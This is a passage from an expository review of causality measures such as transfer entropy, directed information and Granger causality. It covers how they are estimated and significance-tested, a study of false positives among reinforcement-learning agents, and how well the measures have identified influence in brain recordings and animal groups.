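*Estimating the Directed Information and Testing for Causality* (2015) gives a matching result for estimates made by counting. It also shows that, with N observations, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N when there is no influence, but only in proportion to 1/√N when there is some. Halving the error in the estimated size of a real influence therefore takes four times as much data.

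Nearest-neighbour methods handle continuous readings without sorting them into levels. The best known adapts an estimator of mutual information by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. Each moment in the record becomes a point whose coordinates are the target's next value, the target's past and the source's past. For each point, the investigator finds the distance to its Kth nearest neighbour, where K is a small number such as four, and then counts the points that lie within that distance on some of the coordinates only. Let a be the count using the target's past alone, b the count using both pasts, and c the count using the target's past and next value. The estimate in nats is

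ψ(K) + average of [ψ(a + 1) − ψ(b + 1) − ψ(c + 1)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Among moments with a similar target past, the formula compares how many agree on both the source's past and the next value with how many would agree by chance.

The distance shrinks where points are crowded and grows where they are sparse, so the method makes good use of small samples. *JIDT* (2014), which describes a software toolkit for these measures, calls the method "best of breed" for continuous data. The method requires probabilities that vary smoothly, and its error grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Tsur and colleagues recommend it only for data with few dimensions.

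Jiao and colleagues use context-tree weighting, which avoids committing to one history length. Each node of the tree represents a context, meaning a particular run of recent values, and stores counts of the values that followed it. Suppose that in a binary series the context "1" has been followed by 0 three times and by 1 once. That node's own estimate of the probability that the next value is 1 is then (1 + ½)/(4 + 1) = 0.3. The added half keeps every probability above zero. The method then averages each node's own estimate with the combined estimate from the longer contexts below it. The two start with equal weight, and as data accumulate, the weight shifts towards the contexts that have predicted best.

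Jiao and colleagues use this method to predict the target with and without the source, and compute directed information from the difference. They proved that the estimates converge on the true rate for stationary series with finitely many values, if the tree is at least as deep as the memory of the process. The number of contexts grows exponentially with depth, so the method suits series with few possible values and short memories. They found a substantial flow of information from the Dow Jones index to Hong Kong's Hang Seng index, and little in the other direction, in daily data from 1990 to 2011. Nobody knows the true influence between the two markets, so this result can't show whether the estimates are accurate.

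Neural estimators make the weakest assumptions about the form of the data. The directed information neural estimator, DINE, uses two networks. One receives the past of both the source and the target, and the other receives only the target's past. Researchers train each network to distinguish the target's actual next values from random ones, and the gap between the networks' scores estimates the directed information rate. A later version, TREET, estimates transfer entropy with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) argues that transformers suit this task because predicting the next item from a limited window of earlier ones is already most of the calculation. DINE converges to the correct value as the amount of data grows without limit, but Tsur and colleagues note that it has no guarantee for any finite sample.

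*TENDE* (2025) introduces an estimator based on diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with dimension, so *Embedded Polygon Symbolic Transfer Entropy (EPSTE)* (2026) simplifies the data by converting brain-imaging series into geometric tokens before estimation. An older way of simplifying data replaces readings with their rank order, but the *JIDT* paper warns that this can mislead when the order does not contain all the relevant information.

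### Surrogate tests and many pairs

Estimates for unrelated series are rarely zero, so the investigator needs to know how large a value chance can produce. A surrogate test measures this by repeating the calculation on altered copies of the data. The simplest way to make a copy is to shuffle the source's values in time and leave the target unchanged. For histories longer than one step, the method in *JIDT* shuffles whole stretches of source history as units, because shuffling single values would also destroy the source's internal pattern. The surrogates would then no longer have the same bias as the real estimate.

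The p-value is the proportion of all the values, real and surrogate, that are at least as large as the real one. With 200 surrogates and a threshold of 0.05, the result is significant if at most nine surrogates match or exceed the real value. Unrelated series should produce a significant result 10 times in 201, or 4.98 per cent of the time.

These false positives accumulate when an investigator tests a whole network. Kirkley examined hourly air-quality ratings from 18 stations in Hong Kong in April 2025. Eighteen stations form 306 ordered pairs, so a 5 per cent test would give about 15 false links if no station's readings helped to predict another's. The standard test found 93 links. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, 32 remained. The reduced transfer entropy gave 20, of which 15 were among the 32. The true links are unknown, and dust storms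 that month may have acted as a common driver, so the shorter list is not necessarily more accurate.

Stricter significance thresholds also require more surrogates. With 200 surrogates, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. A Bonferroni correction for 20 pairs sets the threshold at 0.0025, so no result could be significant, however strong the influence.

### Learning agents that never met

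Shuffling makes a fair comparison only if the source's values could equally well have come in a different order, which is untrue of a series whose statistics change over time. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026) measured how much this distorts the comparison in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using pairs of learning agents that could not have influenced each other.

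Their agents learned two games by trial and error. In the public goods game, a social dilemma, each player decides in every round whether to cooperate, knowing only how many players cooperated in the previous round. In the congestion game, agents advance along a corridor, and the payoff depends on how many arrive together. The agents chose at random at first. The rate of random choice then fell on a fixed schedule, reaching its minimum of 2 per cent at round 7,823 of 12,000.

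Papadopoulos and Psannis repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. For each seed and game, they ran six separate matches and drew 20 ordered pairs of agents from different matches, which gave 2,000 pairs per game with no true influence. They estimated transfer entropy by counting, with one step of history and the Miller–Madow correction, and tested each value against 200 surrogates at the 5 per cent level. The table shows how often the test found an influence.

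| Method | Public goods, one learner per match | Congestion, four learners per match |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record, ordinary shuffling | 100.00% | 99.95% |
| Whole record, circular time shifts | 100.00% | 98.2% |
| Early training removed | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Whole record, shuffling within blocks | 5.25% | 5.50% |
| Whole record, conditioning on training time | 5.05% | 8.55% |

The ordinary test failed almost every time when the early training period was included. Using only rounds 8,000 to 12,000 solved the problem in the public goods game, but the error rate in the congestion game was still more than twice what was expected. The low figure of 3.05 per cent comes from the estimator. The agents hardly ever varied their choices in those later rounds, and artificial stationary series with equally rare events gave a similar figure of 2.65 per cent.

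Shared drift can make one process appear to influence another when it does not. Suppose two independent coins each land heads 50 per cent of the time in the first half of a record and 2 per cent of the time in the second half. A head on the source coin is strong evidence that the toss came from the first half, when the target coin also landed heads often. After a tail on the target, the target's next toss is a head 47 per cent of the time if the source's last toss was a head, but only 12 per cent of the time if the source's last toss was a tail. The coins are independent within each half, and pooling the halves creates the dependence. Conditioning on the target's last toss does not remove this dependence, because one toss is not enough to determine which half it came from.

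Ordinary shuffling spreads the source's heads evenly over the record, so a head no longer indicates the date. The surrogates therefore lose the dependence that comes from drift, and the real value is clearly higher than theirs. Papadopoulos and Psannis point out that the test is statistically correct, because the pooled series are dependent. Interpreting that dependence as influence is a mistake.

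A circular time shift moves the whole source series along by some number of steps and wraps the end round to the start. This preserves the order of events within the source but pairs the early part of one agent's training with a later part of the other's, so it too breaks the dependence that drift creates. Shuffling within blocks avoids this. Papadopoulos and Psannis divided training into 32 blocks of 375 rounds and shuffled the source only inside each block. Every surrogate then has the same number of cooperative choices per block as the real series, and indicates the stage of training equally well. In a smaller trial in the public goods game, any number of blocks from 16 to 256 gave an acceptable error rate, while four blocks gave an error rate of 78 per cent.

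Several checks support the explanation. Early windows of 4,000 rounds gave false-positive rates of 99.5 and 99.0 per cent in the two games, so the length of the full record was not the cause. In the public goods game, giving each agent its own schedule left the false-positive rate at 100 per cent. Fixing the rate of random choice from the start cut false positives to 23.5 per cent, which suggests that learning itself also causes drift. Artificial coin series with the same decline, but no agents or game, gave a false-positive rate of 100 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for series with the same overall frequency of heads but no decline. Changing the estimator did not help. In a version with continuous actions, the nearest-neighbour method gave false positives for 39 of 40 pairs.

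### Detecting real links, and a control that defeats every remedy

Papadopoulos and Psannis also checked whether the corrected tests could find real links, since a test that never gave a positive result would have no false positives. They took pairs from the public goods game and made the target copy the source's previous action with a chosen probability. The table gives the percentage of 200 pairs in which each method detected an influence.

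| Chance of copying | Early training removed | Conditioning on training time | Shuffling within blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 15.5 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| 2% | 26.5 | 21.0 | 39.5 |
| 4% | 48.5 | 58.0 | 82.5 |
| 8% | 82.0 | 98.0 | 100 |
| 16% | 99.0 | 100 | 100 |

The uncorrected test was positive for every pair at every strength, including zero, so it could not distinguish linked pairs from unlinked ones. Among the corrected tests, shuffling within blocks found the most links. Its lead over conditioning was wider in the congestion game, where it detected 89 per cent of links at a 4 per cent chance of copying and conditioning detected 61 per cent. All three corrected tests missed most links at a 2 per cent chance of copying, which corresponds to about 0.0004 bits of transfer, so a negative result after 12,000 rounds does not rule out a weak influence.

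The advantage also depends on how quickly the influence acts. In another experiment, Papadopoulos and Psannis added agents that ignored everything they observed and whose rate of cooperation changed slowly over the match. These agents could affect the learners through the public count of cooperators. Shuffling within blocks detected this influence in 43 per cent of pairs, and removing early training detected it in 58 per cent. The influence came from the slow change in cooperation, which within-block surrogates preserve, so the surrogates contained much of the effect the test was meant to detect.

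The remedies also failed in one of the controls with no influence between agents. The public goods matches had one learner playing against a fixed strategy, while the congestion matches had four learners. To separate the effects of the game and the number of learners, Papadopoulos and Psannis ran the public goods game with four learners and again compared agents from separate matches. Removing early training now gave 8.20 per cent false positives, shuffling within blocks gave 9.80 per cent, and conditioning on training time gave 20.25 per cent. All three rates are clearly above the expected 5 per cent. With early training removed, most of the difference between the two games had come from the number of learners.

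The results of a standard stationarity test partly explain this. The test classed 95.7 per cent of the late series as stationary with one learner, but only 43.7 per cent with four. Several agents adapting to one another may take longer to settle, though the experiment did not establish what kept changing. The test also does not reliably predict the error rate. More of the congestion series passed it (56.8 per cent) than of the series from the four-learner public goods game, but the congestion series had more false positives after early training was removed.

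Shuffling within blocks also requires drift to be slow compared with the length of a block. When Papadopoulos and Psannis made the probabilities in artificial series vary quickly, the method's false-positive rate rose to 31.75 per cent. For data from repeated trials, neuroscientists compare many runs at the same moment instead of pooling one run over time. This approach gave three false positives in 60 tests on the agents across the two games, but each test needed 30 or 50 independent runs. None of the remedies tried is reliable for an investigator with a single record and drift of unknown origin and speed.

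## How well have they identified who drives whom in the brain?

A sound estimate with a correct significance test can show that one recorded signal helps to predict another. To test whether the apparent driver is the real one, researchers need a case in which they already know the direction of influence. Such cases are scarce in neuroscience, so researchers have mostly relied on simulated networks, and occasionally on animals in which they could record the same activity more directly. Granger causality and directed information have recovered the right links from simulated nerve-cell activity. Granger causality has done much worse with brain scans, which record blood flow instead of the cells' own activity.

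### What each recording contains

Nerve cells signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A fine electrode in the tissue can time a nearby cell's spikes to about a millisecond, which is precise enough to show which of two cells fired first. But it records only a few cells, and any of the unrecorded cells around them may be driving more than one of them. The electrode also picks up the local field potential, a voltage that sums the activity of many cells near its tip.

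Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses magnetic sensors outside the head. Both are fast and cover the whole brain, but each sensor picks up signals from many regions at once. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) locates activity much more precisely, but it detects the changes in blood flow and oxygen that follow neural activity, and its time resolution is about two seconds.

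The type of recording affects the choice of measure. Spike trains are series of discrete events and are far from Gaussian, so *Inferring neural information flow from spiking data* recommends measures such as directed information, which do not assume a linear Gaussian model.

### Directed information between motor-cortex neurons

In *Estimating the directed information to infer causal relationships* (2010), Quinn, Coleman and colleagues tested directed information on six simulated neurons with six direct links. Neuron A drove C, B drove D, A and B both drove E, and C and D both drove F. The team ran the 160-second simulation 20 times. For every ordered pair of neurons, they fitted a model in which one neuron's chance of spiking depends on its own recent spikes and the other's.

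This pairwise analysis found all six direct links in every run. It also found eight indirect ones, such as a link from A to F that passes through C. Quinn and colleagues then applied Kramer's causal conditioning, which removes whatever a third neuron's record already explains. This kept all the direct links and left false links only between E and F, which share distant causes but have no direct connection. Nine runs had no false link, nine had one, and two had false links in both directions. The estimates for these false links were smaller than their margins of error, so a stricter rule would have eliminated them.

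The conditions were favourable because the estimator used the same kind of model that had generated the data, the recording included every neuron, and the influences were strong. Directed information from A to C was about 40 per cent of C's entropy, and from B to D it was about 90 per cent of D's.

Quinn and colleagues next analysed recordings from the motor cortex of one monkey as it moved a cursor to targets. They used only the 37 most active of the 115 recorded neurons, and only the first 500 seconds of an hour of data. Most of the influences they found were between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the receiving neuron's entropy, far weaker than in the simulation. Many of the links ran along one diagonal of the electrode array. Quinn and colleagues regard this as promising because earlier work had found waves of electrical activity travelling across the motor cortex.

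The agreement is only weak evidence that the links are real influences. A wave that reaches one neuron before another could make the earlier neuron's spikes predict the later neuron's, even if neither affects the other. Nobody knew the physical wiring of this patch of cortex, and Quinn and colleagues acknowledge that the recorded cells might be connected only through unrecorded cells.

Other work on spikes also tests a method on simulations with known links before applying it to an animal whose links are unknown. *A Granger Causality Measure for Point Process Models* (2011) adapted Granger causality to spikes, recovered simulated interactions with high accuracy, and reported many links in a cat's motor cortex. *Assessing functional connectivity of neural ensembles using directed information* found that directed information could detect connections better than correlation could in physiologically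 realistic simulations.

### Mixed, noisy and filtered signals

Electrical currents spread through the brain, skull and scalp, so the signal from one source reaches several EEG electrodes at almost the same time. This is called volume conduction, and MEG has a similar problem called field spread. According to *Embedded Polygon Symbolic Transfer Entropy (EPSTE)*, this mixing can make Granger estimates unstable, produce false links, or make a link appear to run both ways.

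Suppose a brain source produces a slowly varying signal, X, in which each value is 0.95 times the previous one plus a random change with variance 1. Two electrodes record X with independent noise, which has variance 5 at one electrode and 20 at the other. The Granger statistic is 0.073 from the cleaner electrode to the noisier one and 0.024 in the other direction, even though nothing passes between the electrodes. Each record helps to predict the other because two noisy readings of X's past predict better than one, and the cleaner record helps more.

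Noise can also reverse the apparent direction of a real influence. Suppose a second region, Y, copies X exactly, one step later. With perfect recordings, X's past predicts Y without error, and Y's past adds nothing to the forecast of X. If only the recording of X has noise, with variance 20 (about twice the variance of X), the Granger statistic from X to Y drops to 0.049, while the statistic from Y to X rises from zero to 0.094. This happens because Y contains a late but accurate record of X, which helps predict the noisy version. Quinn and colleagues note that investigators usually compare the two values and take the larger as the direction of influence, which would give the wrong answer here. The values are exact for an unlimited record, so neither more data nor a better estimator would correct them.

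Filtering is less harmful in principle. Barnett and Seth showed in 2011 that Granger causality can remain the same after filtering. This holds when each original series can be reconstructed from the past of its filtered version, because the filtered pasts then contain the same information as the original pasts and give equally good forecasts. A pure delay fails this condition because the filtered series does not yet include the most recent values. Even a filter that meets it can make the series depend on a much longer history, so a model with only a few past steps may fit badly.

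Investigators can try to separate the sources before they estimate influence, but this requires further assumptions about how the signals mixed. In EEG work too, they rarely know the true direction of influence. *Quantification of Effective Connectivity in the Brain* reports that directed information outperformed Granger causality on several artificial systems, including linear mixtures. It also tested directed information on real EEG, recorded when people made errors, by checking whether the result matched the flow that previous studies had predicted between two parts of the prefrontal cortex. A match with that prediction would be weaker evidence than a match with a known direction.

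### Blood-flow delays in epileptic rats

David, Guillemain and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, compared inferences from brain scans with recordings from electrodes in the brain. They used a strain of rat bred to have absence seizures, which last about 20 seconds and recur roughly every minute when the animal is at rest. Earlier recordings had traced the seizures to a part of the cortex that receives touch signals from the face. The team scanned six rats every three seconds and implanted electrodes in five others. They examined this area and two deeper structures, the thalamus and the striatum.

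The researchers first applied Granger causality directly to the scans. Then they estimated each region's blood-flow response with a biophysical model, removed its effect, and repeated the analysis. The numbers in the table are the Granger statistic in the stronger direction minus that in the weaker one. The electrode results come from an asymmetric measure of synchrony between the signals.

| Pair of regions | Granger causality, raw scans | Granger causality, blood-flow effects removed | Electrodes |
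|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex and striatum | Striatum drives cortex (0.047) | Cortex drives striatum (0.017) | Cortex drives striatum |
| Cortex and thalamus | No clear direction (0.000) | Cortex drives thalamus (0.032) | Cortex drives thalamus |
| Striatum and thalamus | Striatum drives thalamus (0.011) | Striatum drives thalamus (0.010) | No clear direction |

The raw scans therefore indicated the wrong driver, with high statistical significance (p < 0.001 for the false influence of the striatum on the cortex). The electrodes recorded the cortex's first spike of electrical activity 5.5 milliseconds before the thalamus's and 10 milliseconds before the striatum's, but in the scans the cortex appeared to follow because its blood-flow response was slower. At half its height, the modelled response lasted 21 seconds in the cortex, compared with 8.5 seconds in the striatum and 7 in the thalamus.

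Removing the blood-flow effects corrected the results for both pairs that involved the cortex, but the analysis still showed a significant influence of the striatum on the thalamus, which the electrode recordings did not confirm. A rival method, dynamic causal modelling, also identified the cortex as the driver. It specifies several possible networks in advance, each with a model of how neural activity produces the blood-flow signal, and selects the one that best explains the data. David and colleagues found its results more consistent from rat to rat than those of Granger causality.

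The electrode recordings are a better standard than the scans, but they don't establish direction as an intervention could. Timing and synchrony could both mislead if an unrecorded region drove all three recorded regions, and in one of the five rats the thalamus came slightly before the cortex. The paper mentions an unpublished experiment that gives stronger support, in which blocking activity in this part of the cortex with a toxin suppressed the seizures.

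Most human studies have no electrode recordings to compare their results with. *Directed functional connectivity using dynamic graphical models* notes that the size of the error from blood-flow differences is usually unknown in real data. *BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy* links the directions of influence that appear in scans to the layout of blood vessels.

Wen, Rangarajan and Ding (2013), in *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?*, point out that researchers often care only about how Granger causality changes between two conditions or differs between patients and healthy people. A fixed blood-flow delay might matter less for such comparisons. But in David and colleagues' rats, the blood-flow response was abnormally slow in the region where the seizures began, so researchers comparing them with healthy rats could mistake a difference in blood flow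 for a difference in neural influence.

### Simulated scans with known networks

In 2011, Smith and colleagues at Oxford's FMRIB centre published the best-known comparison of network methods for fMRI. They generated artificial scans from networks they had designed, running 28 simulations with 50 simulated subjects each. The study's web page, *NetSim*, reports that lag-based methods, which include Granger causality, "perform very poorly". Several methods that ignore time order were good at detecting whether two regions were connected. Direction was harder to detect with every method, although Patel's τ, which also ignores time order, was reasonably successful.

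The simulator's settings, described in *Estimating feedforward and feedback effective connections from fMRI time series* (Sanchez-Romero, Ramsey and colleagues, 2019), help to explain the result. One region affected another after about 50 milliseconds. Smith and colleagues chose this delay from the upper end of the realistic range to give lag-based methods the best chance of working. The delay of the blood-flow response varied between regions with a standard deviation of half a second. If these delays are independent and normally distributed, the blood-flow signals of two connected regions appear in the wrong order about 47 per cent of the time. The scanner took a reading only every three seconds, 60 times the neural delay, so a ten-minute session gave 200 readings.

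Sanchez-Romero and colleagues repeated the exercise with the same simulator, taking a reading every 1.2 seconds and joining ten sessions to get 5,000 readings. They concentrated on networks with feedback, which only two of the 28 original simulations had included. Granger causality now found most of the true directed links, but it also reported many one-way links as two-way. It and one other method produced by far the most false two-way links. This error is especially damaging in a search for feedback loops.

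Sanchez-Romero and colleagues introduced two new methods that did better. The methods found over 80 per cent of the true directions, and over 80 per cent of the directions they reported were correct. Both ignore time order and use departures from the Gaussian distribution instead. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues tested their own methods on simulated data, and they accept that the realism of any simulator is open to question.

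### The dispute over bias and interpretation

In *A study of problems encountered in Granger causality analysis from a neuroscience perspective* (2017), Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon examined Geweke's version of Granger causality, which divides an influence among frequencies and so seems well suited to brain rhythms. They argued that the usual estimates are biased or highly variable, and that even the correct values do not explain what neuroscientists want to explain.

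The objection about bias concerns the common practice of fitting the restricted and full forecasts separately. Stokes and Purdon simulated a chain of three regions with rhythms of 40, 10 and 50 cycles per second, in which each value depends on the previous three steps. If the model leaves out one region, the remaining series generally depend on an unlimited number of past steps. A restricted model that uses only three steps therefore gives a biased answer, while one that uses 20 has so many parameters that its estimates vary widely from one record to the next.

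Two groups replied that a solution already existed. An investigator can fit the full model once and derive the restricted forecast from it mathematically, instead of fitting a second model. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, applied this method to 10,000 simulated records of 500 observations each from the same chain, and the exaggerated bias and variability disappeared. Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, obtained the same improvement in 100 simulations, with negligible values where there was no link.

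Stokes and Purdon (2017, *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*) agreed that a single fit solves this problem, and withdrew their statement that the widely used MVGC software of Barnett and Seth relied on separate fits. They maintained that the warning was useful, because many analysts continued to fit the two models separately.

The objection about interpretation is based on a simulation of two regions, in which a transmitter with a rhythm of 50 cycles per second drives a receiver. Stokes and Purdon set the receiver's own rhythm to 10, 30 or 50 cycles per second. The receiver behaved differently in each case, but the Granger causality at each frequency was the same in all three. A researcher therefore couldn't use the measure to explain why the receiver oscillates at 10 cycles per second.

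Barnett and colleagues answered that this independence from the receiver was already well known and is not a fault. In their view, Granger causality measures directed information flow between observed signals, while methods such as dynamic causal modelling are meant to identify the physical mechanism. Dynamic causal modelling needs a small set of well-founded hypotheses, so they consider Granger causality better suited to exploration. Faes and colleagues proposed also multiplying the receiver's power at each frequency by the fraction that comes from the transmitter. This separates the receiver's own rhythm from the part that the transmitter causes, and so distinguishes the three cases that the Granger values alone could not.

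Stokes and Purdon doubted that investigators would keep information flow and mechanism distinct in practice, because they want to explain their data and will tend to read an arrow as a mechanism. They also argued that a Granger value describes the fitted model, so anyone reporting one should report the model too. Neither reply disputes that Granger causality can leave the mechanism unidentified. The disagreement is about whether it is useful despite that limitation.

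Better estimation has therefore answered the objection about bias, at least for the linear systems in these simulations. Barnett and colleagues list problems that remain: statistics that change over time, nonlinearity, outside influences, noise, sampling rates and the pooling of signals over time or space. For example, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues used Barnett and Seth's method for Granger causality on simulated scans and still found many false two-way links.

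### Stimulation and known wiring

Activity alone may not reveal a circuit's wiring, even with perfect recordings. Srinivasan and Stevens (2011), in *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, discuss a study by Kispersky and colleagues in which Granger causality failed because the neural circuit was robust. Brain circuits often keep working as the animal needs even after their properties change considerably, so circuits with different connections can produce similar activity.

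A wiring diagram helps, but *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) notes that passive recordings do not determine a circuit's connection strengths and other parameters, even when all its connections are known. It recommends intervention, including optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified cells on or off. But light scatters in tissue, and the stimulation light can interfere with the light used for recording.

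Simulated networks again allow a direct check. *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* (2026) estimated the connections among 12 simulated neurons over 900 time steps, with 66 per cent of the network measured. The main method recovered most of the network using covariances, which measure how strongly the neurons vary together. A further step based on Granger causality then pruned the network by removing a connection if two neurons varied together more strongly at the same moment than one time step apart. In the typical run, this pruning kept every true connection and reduced the error by about another 6 per cent. The final error was 0.094, compared with 0.54 for guessing.

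Another approach is to stimulate cells as part of the measurement. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes doing this in the fly brain by combining optogenetics, which uses light to stimulate cells, with a statistical technique called instrumental variables. It tests the idea in simulations based on the fly's wiring diagram. The experimenter would control the light, so it would not depend on the brain's activity. If the light affects downstream cells only through the cell it stimulates, any change in them that follows the light reveals that cell's influence.

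In *Single-Cell Perturbations Reveal Selective Modulation of Causal Connectivity During Decision-Making* (2026), researchers stimulated individual cortical neurons in living mice while imaging others, as the mice moved through a virtual maze. In 11 of 20 sessions, they stimulated the same neurons again afterwards with the screen dark. As the title indicates, a neuron's influence on its neighbours changed selectively during decision-making. A map of influences that is correct for one recording may therefore be wrong for the same brain during another task.

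## How well have they identified leaders and drivers in animal groups and ecosystems?

Researchers who study animals can sometimes replace one of the participants with a machine whose movements they control, which neuroscientists can rarely do. In these experiments, transfer entropy has usually given the right direction of influence. It has been less reliable with wild animals filmed for a second or two, and has performed poorly on diseases that rise and fall with the same seasons. Ecologists have raised a theoretical objection to Granger's test, which led some of them to a rival method that estimates causes from their effects.

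### What counts as leading

Krause and colleagues defined leadership as starting new directions of movement that other group members readily follow. *Behavioral Teleporting of Individual Ethograms onto Inanimate Robots*, a study of zebrafish, adopts this definition. Under this definition, the others must move because the leader did, but a record of positions shows only who moved first. If two fish notice the same shadow and one reacts faster, its turn predicts the other's even though neither is following the other.

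The most influential animal in a group may be behind the others, as when a sheepdog drives a flock. *Extracting Interactions between Flying Bat Pairs Using Model-Free Methods* (Roy, Howes and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines a leader as a bat that influences its partner's motion, whatever its position. Influence on movement can also differ from social rank. Nagy and colleagues used correlations between velocities to infer who led whom in flocks of up to ten pigeons, and the resulting network did not match the birds' social hierarchy, as noted in *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish* (Crosato, Jiang and colleagues, 2017).

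### Robots, ants and termites

*Inferring Causal Relationships in Zebrafish-Robot Interactions through Transfer Entropy* (Porfiri, 2018) reviews experiments that use robotic replicas to establish a known direction of influence. A replica that swims along a preset path can influence a live fish but cannot respond to it. Researchers can also make the replica follow the fish, which adds influence from the fish to the replica.

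*Closed-loop control of zebrafish behaviour in three dimensions using a robotic stimulus* reports the net flow between fish and replica along one axis of the tank, calculated as the transfer entropy in one direction minus that in the other. In three conditions, the replica moved along that axis independently of the fish, and the net flow ran from replica to fish. In two others, the replica followed the fish along that axis, and the net flow ran from fish to replica. The net flow matched the known direction of influence in all five conditions.

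The evidence was strong when the replica followed the fish (p < 0.0001) but weaker when it did not. The weakest result had a p-value of 0.046 in what appears to be a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.09. Each figure is an average over ten trials, so it does not show how often a single trial would give the right answer.

Transfer entropy from the replica to the fish was also higher when the replica followed the fish. The fish may have paid more attention to a replica that responded to it. But the movements of a replica that copies a fish also record the fish's own earlier movements. If the calculation uses too short a history of the fish, it can count that record as transfer from the replica, the same error that inflated the one-step values for the copying machines.

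In a tandem run, one ant or termite guides another that follows close behind, so the leader is easy to identify. *Revealing the structure of information flows discriminates similar animal social behaviors* reduced each animal's path to clockwise and anticlockwise turns. In all three species tested, the leader's turns predicted the follower's better than the reverse. The ant leader knows the route, while the termite leader is searching at random for a new home. The main direction of information flow was the same in both, so it does not by itself show whether a leader knows where it is going.

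### Simulated zebrafish and wild bats

The best evidence on error rates for single pairs comes from simulation. Butail, Mwaffo and Porfiri (2016), in *Model-free information-theoretic approach to infer leadership in pairs of zebrafish*, simulated 200 pairs for two minutes each, using a swimming model fitted to recordings of 17 real pairs. In 100 of the simulated pairs, only one fish responded to the other, and in the remaining 100, both responded equally. The task was to decide whether a pair had a leader and, if so, which fish it was.

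Net transfer entropy was right for 87.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 72.5 per cent for finding the time lag with the highest correlation and 53.5 per cent for comparing the timing of sudden turns. Calling every pair leaderless would have been right for half the pairs.

These conditions made detection easier. Butail and colleagues set the responses to the strongest values they had found in real fish, about 2.5 times the average for aligning with a partner and over four times the average for approaching one. They also chose the settings that worked best on the same 200 pairs, so accuracy on new pairs would probably be lower. When they varied the response strengths, net transfer entropy rose with the follower's tendency to align (a correlation of 0.56). Its correlation with the tendency to approach was 0.25 and not significant.

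Results from wild bats are much less certain. Orange and Abaid (2015), in *A transfer entropy analysis of leader-follower interactions in flying bats*, filmed ten pairs in a cave in Jinan, China, and calculated 40 times a second how sharply each bat was turning. With a delay of one step, the average transfer entropy was about the same in both directions, and about the same as between bats that had flown at different times.

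Orange and Abaid then compared the rear bat's turning with the front bat's at roughly the same place in the cave, which meant a delay of 0.44 to 0.92 seconds. The average flow from front to rear was now the highest, but not significantly so (p-values of 0.30 or more). Even a significant difference would have been ambiguous, because the cave walls could make any two bats turn at the same place, and the comparison with unrelated bats used random delays, which would not reveal this effect. The records were also very short for a method that sorts readings into ten levels, since some pairs may have been in view together for less than a second.

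Roy and colleagues analysed 30 pairs, 20 of which encountered a maze of thin films. In the ten pairs that flew without obstacles, they found significant influence from the rear bat to the front one, the opposite of the earlier trend. These may be the same ten pairs, since both studies describe six GoPro cameras filming at 60 frames a second in a cave in the same province. Roy and colleagues joined the records of different pairs end to end and used the number of readings, not the number of pairs, as the sample size. They also interpolated 180 readings a second from footage shot at 60 or 25 frames a second. The two studies do not settle which bat leads.

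### Schools of fish and teams of people

Transfer entropy is an average over a whole record, but the logarithm inside the average also has a value at each moment. This value, called the local transfer entropy, can be negative. Suppose an observer who knows only a fish's past estimates a 10 per cent chance that it will turn next. If a neighbour's behaviour raises this estimate to 40 per cent and the fish turns, the local value is log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2 bits. If the neighbour's behaviour lowers the estimate to 5 per cent and the fish turns anyway, the value is −1 bit, because knowing the neighbour's behaviour made the observer's prediction worse.

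Crosato and colleagues used local transfer entropy to study 455 spontaneous U-turns by groups of five fish in a ring-shaped tank, filmed in ten one-hour trials. Transfer entropy was highest during the turns. Local transfer entropy to a turning fish was positive from fish that had already turned and negative from fish that had not. As a source, the first fish to turn therefore had only positive peaks, and the last had only negative ones. Average transfer entropy was greatest at a delay of 0.12 seconds, a plausible reaction time.

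The order of turning could produce much of this pattern without any fish influencing another. If fish tend to turn in quick succession for any reason, one fish's turn predicts that others will soon follow. Crosato and colleagues state that they measured what an outside observer could predict, not causal effect. They also assumed that all the fish behave alike and pooled the data from every pair. Their results therefore describe whichever fish turned first on each occasion, not a particular fish that usually leads.

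In larger groups, two fish that follow the same leader can appear to influence each other. *Probing Asymmetric Interactions with Time-Separated Mutual Information*, a study of golden shiners, observes that the transfer entropy from the real leader is usually larger, but that short, noisy records may not show the difference clearly. It proposes measuring the mutual information between one animal's present state and another's past. This needs less data because it leaves out the first animal's own past, but it therefore cannot show whether the second animal's past adds anything to what the first animal's own past already predicts.

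*Speed, slope, and synchrony*, a 2026 field study of search-and-rescue teams, uses transfer entropy to measure information flow from the speed of each team's elected leader to the speed of each follower. The election identifies the leader but does not determine who sets the pace, since a leader may slow down for a tired follower.

### How a species' own past can hide a cause

Ecologists who study whole populations often have only one reading a year, and they cannot replace a species with something they control. In *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (2012), Sugihara, May and colleagues argued that Granger's test can fail for ecosystems even with perfect data. The test requires separability, meaning that information about a cause appears only in the cause's own record. In a deterministic system, where the present state completely fixes the next one, the history of an affected species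 already contains that information.

One of their examples has two species, X and Y, each of which reduces the other's growth:

Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ(3.8 − 3.8Xₜ − 0.02Yₜ)

Yₜ₊₁ = Yₜ(3.5 − 3.5Yₜ − 0.1Xₜ).

The two populations rise and fall together for a while, then move in opposite directions, then seem unrelated. Over 1,000 steps their correlation is only 0.005. Sugihara and colleagues call the temporary correlations "mirage correlations".

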